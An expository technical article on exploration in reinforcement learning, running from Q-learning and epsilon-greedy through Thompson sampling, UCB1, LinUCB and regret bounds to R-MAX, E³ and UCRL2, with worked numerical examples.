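# Exploration under uncertainty in reinforcement learning, from confidence bounds to successor uncertainties

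## Why a learning agent must try actions it is unsure of

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, usually a computer program, can learn to act well from the rewards that follow its actions. Nobody shows the agent the right answer, so it acts, observes the result and adjusts. Programs have learned to play Atari games and Go this way, and the same mathematics applies to choosing an advertisement for a web page or a treatment for the next patient in a clinical trial. In each case, the agent sees only the result of the action it took. An action it has hardly tried may be better than the one it currently prefers, but it can only find out by taking that action, which may bring a lower reward. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration, which is trying uncertain actions, and exploitation, which is taking the action that currently seems best.

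### States, values and a small example

The usual model, in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) and elsewhere, is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and two rules that the agent does not know at the start. One rule gives the probability of each next state, and the other gives the reward. Both depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from a start state, and the horizon H is the number of steps in it. A policy assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each action.

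The agent wants a large return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

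Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the possible next states. An agent with the correct table of Q-values would only need to look up its state and take the action with the highest value.

Suppose three squares stand in a column. Above the top square is an exit that pays nothing, below the bottom square is an exit that pays 1, and either exit ends the episode. The agent can move up or down. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses this corridor to show what the discount factor does. Under the best policy the Q-values are:

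| Square and move | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top, down | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Middle, up | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Middle, down | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Bottom, up | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Bottom, down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the table shows which action is best only in the bottom square. With γ = 1, up and down have equal values in the middle, because a detour doesn't reduce the total reward. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route has the highest value.

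A real agent has to estimate this table from experience. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves an estimated value towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of what comes next. Q-learning applies the idea to the best policy:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α is the step size. In Murphy's worked run the table starts at zero and α is 1. The first episode wanders about, ends at the paying exit and changes a single entry: "bottom, down" becomes 1. The second episode raises "middle, down" to 0.9, and the third raises "top, down" to 0.81. Value creeps backwards from the reward, one square per episode. Before the first visit to the paying exit there is nothing to creep, and every update replaces a zero with a zero.

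Q-learning converges to the correct table if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the agent never stops trying every action in every state. The theorem doesn't specify how the agent should arrange this, or how much reward it loses in the process. Regret measures that loss. For one episode, regret is the expected return of the optimal policy minus that of the policy the agent used, and total regret is the sum over K episodes. An agent that settles on a mediocre policy loses the same amount every episode, so its total regret grows in proportion to K. If an agent learns successfully, its regret per episode falls towards zero. Since total regret depends on the environment, theorists either take the worst case over a class of MDPs or average over a prior distribution of them. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) prefer the average,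 which they call Bayesian regret, because they argue that worst-case design makes algorithms too conservative in typical environments.

### Unknown is not the same as random

A coin of unknown bias is unpredictable both because each toss is random and because we don't know the bias. More tosses reduce only the second kind of uncertainty, which is called epistemic. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the uncertainty that comes from estimating a parameter with finite data. If an action's rewards have standard deviation σ and the agent has taken it n times, the next reward still varies by σ, but the error in the estimated average is only about σ/√n.

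An agent should explore where its uncertainty can shrink with more data. If it earns a bonus for surprise alone, it can get stuck on what Murphy and others call the noisy television, a source of endless unpredictable input with nothing to learn from it. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, make a partial exception for deterministic environments. There, returns vary only because the agent's own choices vary, and the agent can change those choices, so a wide spread of returns is a sign that it can do better. They therefore use both the reducible uncertainty and the spread of returns to guide exploration. They acknowledge that this argument no longer holds when the environment itself is random.

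### How a greedy agent gets stuck

A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, can settle permanently on a worse action. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. B is better by 0.3 per step on average. The agent tries each action once and is greedy from then on. With probability 0.2, B's first reward is 0, which leaves the estimates at 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The agent then takes A on every later step, because A keeps giving 0.5 and B's estimate can't change unless the agent tries B again. After 1,000 steps, it has collected about 300 fewer units of reward than if it had always taken B. A run of low rewards later on can also make the agent abandon B. Counting those cases, and assuming the agent picks B when the estimates are tied, the probability that it abandons B for good is 0.25.

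An agent that overrates an action will take it, see disappointing rewards and correct its estimate, but if it underrates an action, it stops collecting the data that would correct the error. More experience does not help, because it all comes from the action the agent wrongly prefers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists ignoring exploration among the pitfalls in its chapter on TD learning.

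### Random action and its exponential cost

The simplest remedy is to act at random now and then. An epsilon-greedy agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly from all the actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it still chooses the action that looks worse 5% of the time. The agent in the example would therefore keep trying B, and B's estimate would recover sooner or later.

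Random action is a crude fix, though. Osband and colleagues object that it never rules anything out. An action the agent has tried ten thousand times and knows to be bad gets the same 5% chance as one it has tried once. With a fixed ε, the agent keeps taking bad actions forever, so regret again grows in proportion to time. One can shrink ε over the run, but the schedule doesn't depend on which actions still need testing. Moerland and colleagues give an example in which two actions have estimated values of 0 and 2. If the agent's uncertainty about each has a standard deviation of 1, the first action has about an 8% chance of being the better one. If the standard deviation for the first action is 5 instead, that chance rises to about 35%. Epsilon-greedy treats both cases the same. So does Boltzmann exploration, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated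 value and therefore gives the first action 12% both times.

Inefficiency of this sort might be tolerable. What happens when a reward needs a long run of correct steps is much worse. Suppose each state offers two actions, one of which leads on while the other ends the episode, and only L correct choices in a row earn anything. Until the first success the agent has seen no reward, all its estimates tie, and epsilon-greedy amounts to tossing a coin at every step. The chance of success in an episode is 2 to the power −L. For L = 10 that is 1 in 1,024, and the agent needs about 710 episodes for an even chance of one success. For L = 20 it needs about 727,000. (The binary tree on which Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Successor Uncertainties*, test their method has this structure.)

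Small costs along the way make matters worse, as in the "deep-sea" problem of Osband and colleagues. A boat starts at the top left of an N-by-N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right as it goes. Only an unbroken run of moves to the right brings it to a chest in the bottom right corner. The chest holds a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal odds as far as the agent can tell, and each move right along the diagonal costs 0.01/N. A greedy agent never goes to look, since on average the chest is worth nothing and the trip costs something. Seeking information one step at a time does not help either: once the agent has learned which action means "right" in the first square, repeating it there teaches nothing new. Epsilon-greedy now leans the wrong way. In squares where the agent has already learned which move costs something, it makes that move with probability ε/2, and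 with ε = 0.1 ten such moves in a row happen about once in ten trillion episodes. Even a fair coin at every step needs 2 to the power N episodes on average to reach the chest, which for N = 50 is about 1.1 quadrillion. (The paper prints "over a quintillion", a thousand times too many.)

The calculation assumes that what the agent learns in one state is no help in the next, and neural networks break that assumption. When Moerland and colleagues ran a chain in which the correct action was the same in every state, epsilon-greedy solved it, because a network that has learned "go right" in a few places tends to predict it everywhere. To make the task hard again, they had to shuffle the correct action from state to state. A variant that Murphy describes, which repeats each random action for several steps, should also help when the correct action stays the same, but I would not expect it to help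 much under shuffling. Many tasks also give rewards often enough for an agent acting at random to find some and start learning. But the difficulty does appear in standard environments. Moerland and colleagues ran a purely random policy 50,000 times in each of several, and in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge nearly every run gave the same return, much as in the chain.

### The ideal answer, and why nobody can compute it

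For a given set of prior beliefs, there is a best way to explore. Suppose one machine always pays 0.55 and an untried one pays 1 with unknown probability, every probability from 0 to 1 being equally likely. With one play left, the safe machine is better, because the untried one has an expected payoff of 0.5. With two plays left, it is better to try the unknown machine first. Half the time it pays, which raises the estimate of its probability to 2/3, and the agent plays it again. Otherwise the agent switches to the safe machine. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55, or about 1.108, compared with 1.10 for playing the safe machine twice. The expected reward already includes the value of information, without an added bonus for curiosity, because the first result helps the agent make a better second choice.

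The general construction enlarges the state to include what the agent believes. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012), the new state is the old one together with the history so far, or equivalently the posterior distribution over possible environments. The probability of each next state is its average under that posterior, and Bayes' rule determines the next belief. The result is an MDP whose rules the agent knows, so the Bellman equation applies, and solving it gives the Bayes-optimal policy. This policy is optimal relative to the prior, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs can follow it and still do poorly.

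The Bayes-optimal policy is usually impractical to compute exactly because there are too many possible beliefs. For n machines that pay 1 or 0, a belief is a count of wins and losses on each, and Murphy puts the number of beliefs over h plays at the order of h to the power 2n. Two machines and 100 plays give about 4.6 million beliefs, which a computer handles easily, but ten machines give about 3 × 10²². *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that when actions also change the state, the number of combinations of state and belief grows exponentially with the planning horizon. An efficient exact method does exist for some problems, such as independent machines with discounted rewards and no final play. Guez and colleagues approximate the Bayes-optimal policy by searching a tree of simulated futures. With at most a second of computing per step on a ten-by-ten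 grid, they collected an average reward of 32.7, against 21.8 for the best other method they tested there. However, their search converges to the Bayes-optimal policy only in the limit of infinitely many simulations, and O'Donoghue and colleagues warn that direct approximations of this kind can fail badly.

Practical methods therefore replace the exact calculation with simpler ways of tracking the agent's uncertainty. Under optimism, the agent acts as if each uncertain action were as good as the data plausibly allow. If an action turns out to be worse than that, the agent lowers its estimate. Under posterior sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis about the environment at random from its current beliefs and acts optimally for it. As data accumulate, the draws become more alike and exploration fades on its own. In the deep-sea problem, an optimistic agent finds the best policy within N episodes,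 and a posterior-sampling agent finds it within 2N in expectation.

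## Bandit problems, from Thompson's rule to UCB1

A bandit problem is a Markov decision process with only one state. The agent chooses one of N actions, receives a random reward and then faces the same choice again. Its choices affect what it learns but not which state comes next, so it doesn't need to plan a path through states. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, and researchers call the actions arms. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) considered clinical trials a more worthy setting, with treatments as the arms.

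An arm's gap, written Δ, is the best arm's mean reward minus its own. Each play of a worse arm loses that arm's gap on average, so total regret is the sum, over the worse arms, of Δ times the expected number of plays. Analysing a bandit rule therefore only requires counting how often it plays each worse arm.

### Thompson's rule

William Thompson proposed the first method in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933). He saw no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide an action that cannot wait for more data. His rule, Thompson sampling, is posterior sampling applied to a bandit. The agent draws a mean for each arm from its beliefs and plays the arm with the highest draw. The probability that it plays an arm therefore equals the probability, given the data so far, that the arm is the best one.

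When rewards are 1 or 0, a Beta distribution usually represents the agent's belief about an arm's success probability x. Beta(a, b) has density proportional to x^(a−1) · (1−x)^(b−1) and mean a/(a + b). The agent starts from Beta(1, 1), which makes every x from 0 to 1 equally likely. A success adds 1 to a, and a failure adds 1 to b.

Suppose the agent has two such arms, A and B, and has played neither, so each is equally likely to be the better one. The agent draws a higher value for B, plays it and receives a reward of 1. Its belief about B becomes Beta(2, 1), with density 2x. A uniform draw for A falls below x with probability x, so the probability that B is better is the mean of x under the belief about B, which is 2/3. The agent therefore plays A next with probability 1/3. Suppose it does, and receives a reward of 0. Its belief about A becomes Beta(1, 2), under which a draw falls below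 x with probability 2x − x². The probability that B is better is now the integral of 2x(2x − x²) from 0 to 1, which is 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6, so the agent chooses A on the third play with probability 1/6.

A greedy agent would have dropped A at this point. In the earlier example, one arm always gives 0.5 and a better arm happens to give 0 on its first play. If a Thompson-sampling agent already knows the value of the safe arm, its belief about the other is Beta(1, 2), which puts probability 1/4 on a mean above 0.5. The agent therefore plays the better arm with probability 1/4 each time, until a new result from that arm changes its belief. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) extends the method to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the reward, then counts heads as a success and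 tails as a failure.

### Why regret must keep growing

Researchers did not settle until 2012 whether Thompson's rule was optimal, and in the meantime statisticians worked on other rules. In 1952 Herbert Robbins proposed one for two arms. The agent plays the arm with the higher average reward so far, except at a sparse set of times fixed in advance, when it must play the arm it has tried less often. Robbins showed that the average reward per play approaches the mean of the better arm (National Academy of Sciences, *Herbert Robbins*, 2024). But his result does not establish how quickly this happens, and the best schedule for the forced plays depends on the arms' unknown means.

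Lai and Robbins found the limit on how well any such rule can do. As the number of plays T grows, regret must eventually be at least about

ln T × (sum over worse arms of Δ / KL)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one reward from the worse arm gives, on average, that it did not come from the best arm's distribution. If the worse arm pays 1 with probability p and the best arm does so with probability q, KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6 this is 0.0204, so the agent needs about 49 × ln T plays of the worse arm. That is roughly 450 of the first 10,000 plays, which lose about 45 units of reward, and about 680 of the first million.

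The proof compares two worlds. In the first, the arms have means 0.6 and 0.5. In the second, the worse arm's mean is raised to just above 0.6, and the other arm is unchanged. Only rewards from the changed arm distinguish the worlds, and m plays of it typically make the data about exp(m · KL) times as likely in the first world as in the second. If m is clearly below ln T / KL, this ratio is at most about T^(1−ε) for some ε > 0. So if an agent plays the arm this rarely with some fixed probability in the first world, it also does so in the second with probability at least on the order of T^(ε−1). The arm is the best one there, so each such run loses reward proportional to T, and expected regret grows at least as fast as T^ε. A rule that does well in both worlds must therefore keep testing the arm that seems worse.

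The theorem has to assume that the agent does well in both worlds, because an agent that always plays A has no regret when A is best. Lai and Robbins exclude such rules by requiring regret to grow more slowly than every positive power of T for every possible combination of arms. They also assume that each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which the agent knows except for one number. For any possible mean, the family of distributions must also contain one with a very slightly higher mean, because otherwise the second world in the proof might not exist.

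They also gave a rule that reaches the limit. It takes the arms in turn and computes an upper confidence bound for each, a value that the arm's true mean is unlikely to exceed. If the bound is at least as high as the estimated mean of the current leader, the agent plays that arm, and otherwise it plays the leader. In *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (1987), Lai showed that rules based on such bounds are asymptotically optimal from both Bayesian and frequentist viewpoints. However, the bounds were generally hard to compute, and the 1985 guarantee was only asymptotic.

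### UCB1

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, removed both difficulties for rewards between 0 and 1. Their starting point is Hoeffding's inequality. If an arm has mean μ, the average of n independent rewards satisfies

P(average ≤ μ − ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

and the same bound holds for an average that is too high by ε. An optimistic agent wants to add enough to the average that the result is very unlikely to fall below μ. Suppose it accepts a failure probability of t⁻⁴, where t is the number of plays so far. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to t⁻⁴ gives ε = √(2 ln t / n). The resulting algorithm, UCB1, plays each arm once and from then on plays the arm with the largest index:

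average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Suppose that at t = 110, arm A has an average of 0.6 from 100 plays and arm B has 0.5 from 10. The bonuses are √(9.40/100) = 0.31 and √(9.40/10) = 0.97, so the indices are about 0.91 and 1.47, and UCB1 plays B. If B's average stays at 0.5, UCB1 plays it 48 times in a row before A's index is larger. B's initial index of 1.47 is higher than any possible mean because the bonus is large when an arm has few plays.

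The logarithm makes the agent return to arms it has neglected. While an arm goes unplayed, its n stays fixed and ln t grows, so its index rises slowly without limit. In the trap described above, the better arm has an average of 0 after one play, and UCB1 returns to it on the fifth play.

For any number of plays T, Auer and colleagues prove that the regret of UCB1 is at most

8 ln T × (sum over worse arms of 1/Δ) + (1 + π²/3) × (sum of all the gaps)

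The proof counts the plays of one worse arm i. If UCB1 plays i at time t, at least one of these statements must be true:

- The best arm's average is below its true mean by at least its bonus.
- Arm i's average is above its true mean by at least its bonus.
- Arm i's bonus is more than half its gap Δ.

To see why, suppose all three are false. Then the best arm's index is above its true mean, which equals arm i's true mean plus Δ. Δ is at least twice arm i's bonus, and arm i's index is less than its true mean plus twice its bonus. So the best arm has the higher index, and UCB1 would not have played i.

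The third statement becomes false once the agent has played arm i at least 8 ln T / Δ² times, because √(2 ln T / n) is then at most Δ/2. The other two statements require unlucky averages. For given numbers of plays of the two arms, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of each statement by t⁻⁴. The agent's choices determine those numbers, so the proof sums the probabilities over every pair of counts up to t. There are at most t² pairs, so the total at time t is at most 2t⁻². Summing this over all t gives π²/3, or about 3.3 plays. The failure probability uses a fourth power to make this sum finite. Including the plays made before the third statement becomes false, the expected number of plays of arm i is at most 8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3. Multiplying by Δ and summing over the arms gives the theorem.

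The bound grows with T at the right rate, but its constant is large. With means of 0.6 and 0.5 and 10,000 plays, it allows a regret of about 737, compared with 1,000 for always playing the worse arm and about 45 from the Lai–Robbins formula. Part of the excess comes from the proof, and part from the width of the bonus. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) reports that a sharper analysis still gives logarithmic regret when the bonus is slightly more than half as wide. A variant called KL-UCB replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and comes arbitrarily close to the Lai–Robbins constant when rewards are 1 or 0.

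Auer and colleagues also tested variants on seven problems with two or ten arms, for 100,000 plays each. UCB1-TUNED, which shrinks the bonus when an arm's rewards vary little, did substantially better than UCB1 in almost every case, though they could not prove a regret bound for it. An epsilon-greedy agent whose ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t usually performed best when well tuned. But its performance fell quickly with poor tuning, and its guarantee requires a lower bound on the smallest gap, which users rarely know in practice.

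The 1/Δ in the bound grows without limit as the gaps shrink, but an arm that is worse by Δ adds at most ΔT to the regret. Together, these facts give a worst-case regret of order √(NT ln T). No algorithm can do better than order √(NT), which a modified rule called MOSS achieves. By 2022, KL-UCB-switch had combined this worst-case guarantee with the Lai–Robbins constant in a single algorithm for rewards between 0 and 1. All these results concern average regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that UCB's regret in a single run can be proportional to T, with a probability that falls only as a power of T.

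### When arms share features

UCB1 estimates each arm's reward separately, which is impractical when the arms are thousands of articles on a website. Linear methods describe each arm by a vector φ of d features and assume that its expected reward is φᵀθ, where θ is a vector of unknown weights. Each observation then informs the estimates for all arms with related features.

The agent estimates the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small pull towards zero. After taking actions with features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and receiving rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, it computes

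Σ = I + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ + …

θ̂ = Σ⁻¹(φ₁r₁ + φ₂r₂ + …)

where I is the identity matrix. It then takes the action with the largest value of

φᵀθ̂ + α √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)

where α sets the amount of optimism. The quantity φᵀΣ⁻¹φ measures how uncertain the agent is about an action. In ordinary least squares, without the I, and with noise of variance σ² in each reward, the error in θ̂ has covariance σ²Σ⁻¹. The variance of the predicted reward φᵀθ̂ is then σ²φᵀΣ⁻¹φ. There is also a Bayesian reading, as Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*: the posterior over the weights is normal, with mean θ̂ and covariance Σ⁻¹. This holds exactly if the weights have independent standard normal priors and the noise is normal with variance 1.

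If every action has its own feature, φ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Σ is then diagonal, and its entry for an action the agent has taken n times is n + 1, so φᵀΣ⁻¹φ = 1/(n + 1). Without the identity matrix I in Σ, this value is 1/n and the bonus becomes α/√n, which is the UCB1 bonus if α = √(2 ln t).

When actions share features, the matrix also records which features' effects the data cannot separate. Suppose a news site describes articles by two features, "sport" and "video", and has shown ten articles that have both. Then Σ has 11 on the diagonal and 10 elsewhere, and Σ⁻¹ has 11/21 on the diagonal and −10/21 elsewhere. For an article with both features, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ falls from 2 to 2/21, or about 0.10. For an article with sport only, it falls from 1 to 0.52, because the agent has a good estimate of the two weights' sum but no information about their difference. The two weights now have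 a correlation of −10/11, so if sport is worth more than the agent thinks, video is probably worth less. The covariance between the values of two actions with features φ and φ′ is φᵀΣ⁻¹φ′.

*Using Confidence Bounds for Exploitation-Exploration Trade-Offs* (Auer, 2002) introduced linear confidence bounds of this kind and improved the known regret bound from order T^(3/4) to order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. LinUCB, from Li and colleagues, is a simpler version that uses ridge regression. They tested one form with separate weights for each article and another with some shared weights, using records of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. LinUCB raised clicks by 12.5% compared with a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the features, and the advantage grew when data were scarcer.

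LinUCB's regret is hard to bound because the agent's past rewards influence which actions it takes next, so the data in the regression are not independent samples. In *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2011) therefore analyse a modified algorithm, which sorts the plays into groups so that the rewards within each group are independent given the features. Its regret is of order √(Td) up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than such factors. The number of actions affects the bound only through a logarithm. However, the result assumes that expected reward is exactly linear in the features. If it isn't, more data can make φᵀΣ⁻¹φ very small while the prediction stays wrong.

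### Guarantees for Thompson sampling

Thompson's rule received little attention while this theory developed. Interest returned around 2010, when experiments showed that the rule matched or beat the best confidence-bound methods. Proofs soon followed, and Agrawal and Goyal gave the first logarithmic regret bound. For two arms, the bound is of order ln T / Δ + 1/Δ³, and it holds for any fixed pair of means, even though the algorithm uses a prior.

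Agrawal and Goyal could not reuse the argument for UCB1 to analyze Thompson sampling. When UCB1 has rarely played the best arm, the arm's large bonus soon makes the agent return to it. With Thompson sampling, the agent may not return on any given play, because the draw for the best arm may be low. If the agent has never played the best arm but has played another many times and found its mean to be 0.5, it picks the worse arm half the time. Agrawal and Goyal therefore bound the expected wait between one play of the best arm and the next. This is hardest early on, when a few failures can make the wait long.

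Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, then proved that the method reaches the Lai–Robbins constant when rewards are 1 or 0. In their simulations with two arms and 10,000 plays, Thompson sampling always had lower regret than KL-UCB, and the original UCB was much worse than both. It also performed best on a problem with ten arms whose success rates ranged from 1% to 10%. It takes little computation, since it needs just one random draw per arm. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) added a worst-case bound of order √(NT ln T), the same as for UCB1.

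Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, explained why the two methods have such similar guarantees. Let f(a) be the true mean of action a, A* the best action, and Aₜ the action that Thompson sampling takes at time t. Given the data so far, the agent is uncertain about A*, and it chooses Aₜ by drawing from exactly that uncertainty. The two therefore have the same distribution. If U is any function of the actions that depends only on past data, then U(A*) and U(Aₜ) have the same expectation, so one can subtract one and add the other:

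E[f(A*) − f(Aₜ)] = E[f(A*) − U(A*)] + E[U(Aₜ) − f(Aₜ)]

Let U be an upper confidence bound. The first term on the right is rarely positive, because the true mean rarely exceeds the bound. The second is the amount by which the bound overstates the mean of the action the agent took, and it shrinks as the agent takes that action more often. The regret of a UCB algorithm has almost the same decomposition, except that U must be the bound the algorithm uses. For Thompson sampling, U appears only in the proof, so an analyst can choose the tightest valid bound available, and the agent never has to compute it.

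This argument turns many existing results for UCB into bounds on the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling. In linear problems, the agent draws one set of weights from its posterior and takes the best action under those weights. Its Bayesian regret is of order d√T ln T for any compact set of actions, even an infinite one. Unlike the results of Agrawal and Goyal and of Kaufmann and colleagues, the guarantee averages over a prior and assumes that the agent's prior is correct.

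### Where each rule does worse

UCB has trouble when feedback arrives late. It chooses arms deterministically from the data, so it tends to keep choosing the same arm until new data arrives. Suppose that in the example above, where A has given a reward 60 times out of 100 and B 5 times out of 10, the agent must make its next 1,000 plays before it sees any result. UCB1 gives all 1,000 to B. Under Thompson sampling, with beliefs Beta(61, 41) and Beta(6, 6), B has about a 26% chance of being better, so it gets about 260 plays and A gets the rest. If the true means are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, UCB1 loses 100 units of expected reward and Thompson sampling loses about 26. Agrawal and Goyal cite experiments in advertising and news recommendation in which Thompson sampling handled delays better, and suggest that its randomness keeps the agent from being stuck with one bad decision while it waits.

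A UCB method also needs good confidence bounds to perform well, and these are hard to derive for complicated models. Even with good bounds, finding the action with the highest one may be impractical. Russo and Van Roy note that if the possible actions are all the points that satisfy a set of linear constraints, linear UCB has to solve an NP-hard problem at each step. Thompson sampling only has to solve a linear programme, for which fast methods exist. They still think UCB may be preferable when a simple and efficient version is available, because Thompson sampling needs a full probabilistic model of the rewards, including a prior.

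Thompson sampling can perform badly if its prior is wrong. Russo and Van Roy prove that if the true prior's density is never more than ten times that of the agent's prior, Bayesian regret is at most ten times what it would be if the agent's prior were correct. A mild error therefore does limited harm, but the guarantee is weak if the agent's prior gives the truth almost no probability, and disappears if it gives none. In the example where the greedy agent got stuck, suppose a Thompson sampling agent knows that A always pays 0.5 but starts with the belief Beta(1, 99) about B, the better arm, as if it had already seen 98 failures. The chance that a draw for B exceeds 0.5 is 0.5⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so in practice the agent never tries B and never discovers its mistake. UCB1, which has no prior, would play B at the start and keep returning to it.

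## Confidence bounds for environments with many states

In a bandit problem, an agent can test an uncertain action immediately. In an environment with many states, the agent may need several moves to reach such an action, and there may be little uncertainty about those moves. Optimism about the action then has to influence every decision along the route.

Leslie Kaelbling's interval estimation (1993) applied optimism to single choices. As with UCB1, the agent takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) notes that a separate copy of such a rule can be run in each state if all rewards are immediate. When actions also determine the next state, the agent faces a network of bandit problems and has to take that state into account. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl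 and Littman, 2008) reports that early attempts to extend interval estimation to this case did well in experiments but came without proofs.

### How optimism travels along a chain

Suppose four states are in a row, numbered 1 to 4, and the agent can move left or right. Moving left in state 1 keeps the agent there and gives a reward of 0.2, and no other move in the first three states gives any reward. The agent knows all this, but it has never taken an action in state 4. If rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no state can have a value above 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An optimistic agent therefore gives state 4 a value of 10.

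The agent then applies the Bellman equation to all the states at once, and repeats this until the values stop changing:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1.8 | 1.62 | 10 |
| After 1 sweep | 2 | 1.8 | 9 | 10 |
| After 2 sweeps | 2 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| After 3 sweeps | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

At the start, the best plan is to stay in state 1 and collect 0.2 forever, which is worth 2. After three sweeps, moving right from state 1 is worth 7.29, while staying for one more step is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.76, so the agent walks to state 4. The sweeps are calculations that need no new experience. An agent using a separate bandit rule in state 1 would compare two well-tested actions, with rewards of 0.2 for staying and 0 for moving right, and would stay there.

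If state 4 turns out to give no reward and lead only back to state 3, its value falls to 1.46. The other values return to those in the first row, and the agent goes back to state 1. If some action in state 4 instead gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, the value of 10 was correct and the agent is already following the best policy.

### E³ and R-MAX

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved that an agent can learn to act nearly optimally in a general MDP in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states. In their algorithm, E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), an agent in an unfamiliar state takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough to have accurate estimates, it marks the state as known.

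From a known state, the agent makes two plans, using a model in which one extra state stands for everything unknown. The first plan maximises reward and treats leaving the known states as worth nothing. The second maximises the chance of leaving them within a fixed number of steps. Kearns and Singh show that at least one plan works. If the optimal policy earns nearly all its reward within the known states, the first plan can do about as well. Otherwise the optimal policy must often leave them, so the second plan can leave them too. Every exit adds data about an unknown state, and after enough exits all the states are known.

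R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) needs only one plan. In the agent's model, every action that it has not yet tried often enough leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward, Rmax, forever. The agent follows the best policy for this model and never explicitly decides whether to explore.

The proof is short if the model is exact for the known actions. The model then overestimates only the value of unknown actions, so the average reward it predicts for its best policy is at least the true optimum. Let p be the probability that the agent tries an unknown action while following this policy for a given number of steps. The model and the real environment differ only in runs where this happens, so the agent's average reward is at most p × Rmax below the prediction. The agent is therefore close to optimal if p is small and likely to learn something new if p is large.

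The proof requires very large sample sizes. For four states, rewards between 0 and 1, a planning length of four steps and an error of 0.1, the paper's formula requires about 262 million tries of an action before the action counts as known. In practice, a user would choose a much smaller number and lose the guarantee.

Both algorithms also have weak guarantees when converted into regret. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) note in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that the number of steps needed to bring the average loss per step down to ε grows as 1/ε³. The average loss after T steps is then about T^(−1/3), so the total loss is of order T^(2/3), compared with √T for bandits.

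### UCRL2 and the diameter

Jaksch and colleagues reached √T with an algorithm called UCRL2. Unlike R-MAX, it uses partial knowledge of an action from the first visit. It repeats four steps:

1. For each state and action, the agent counts its visits n, averages the rewards and records how often each next state followed.
2. It builds a set of plausible MDPs. Their mean rewards must be within √(3.5 ln(2SAt/δ)/n) of the observed averages, where t is the current time step and δ is the accepted probability of failure. For each state and action, the transition probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by at most √(14S ln(2At/δ)/n), adding up the differences over all next states.
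3. It finds the most favourable MDP in this set and the best policy for it.
4. It follows that policy until its count for some state and action has doubled, and then plans again.

In the third step, the agent uses a version of value iteration, the repeated Bellman updates from the chain example. It sets each reward to the top of its interval, then shifts as much probability as the set allows to the next state with the highest value, taking it from the states with the lowest values. Suppose there are four states and two actions, δ is 0.05, and the agent has tried one action 1,000 times in its first 10,000 steps. It may still shift a probability of 0.44 to the best next state. The agent does this for every state and action at once, so the resulting MDP can be far more favourable than is likely given the data.

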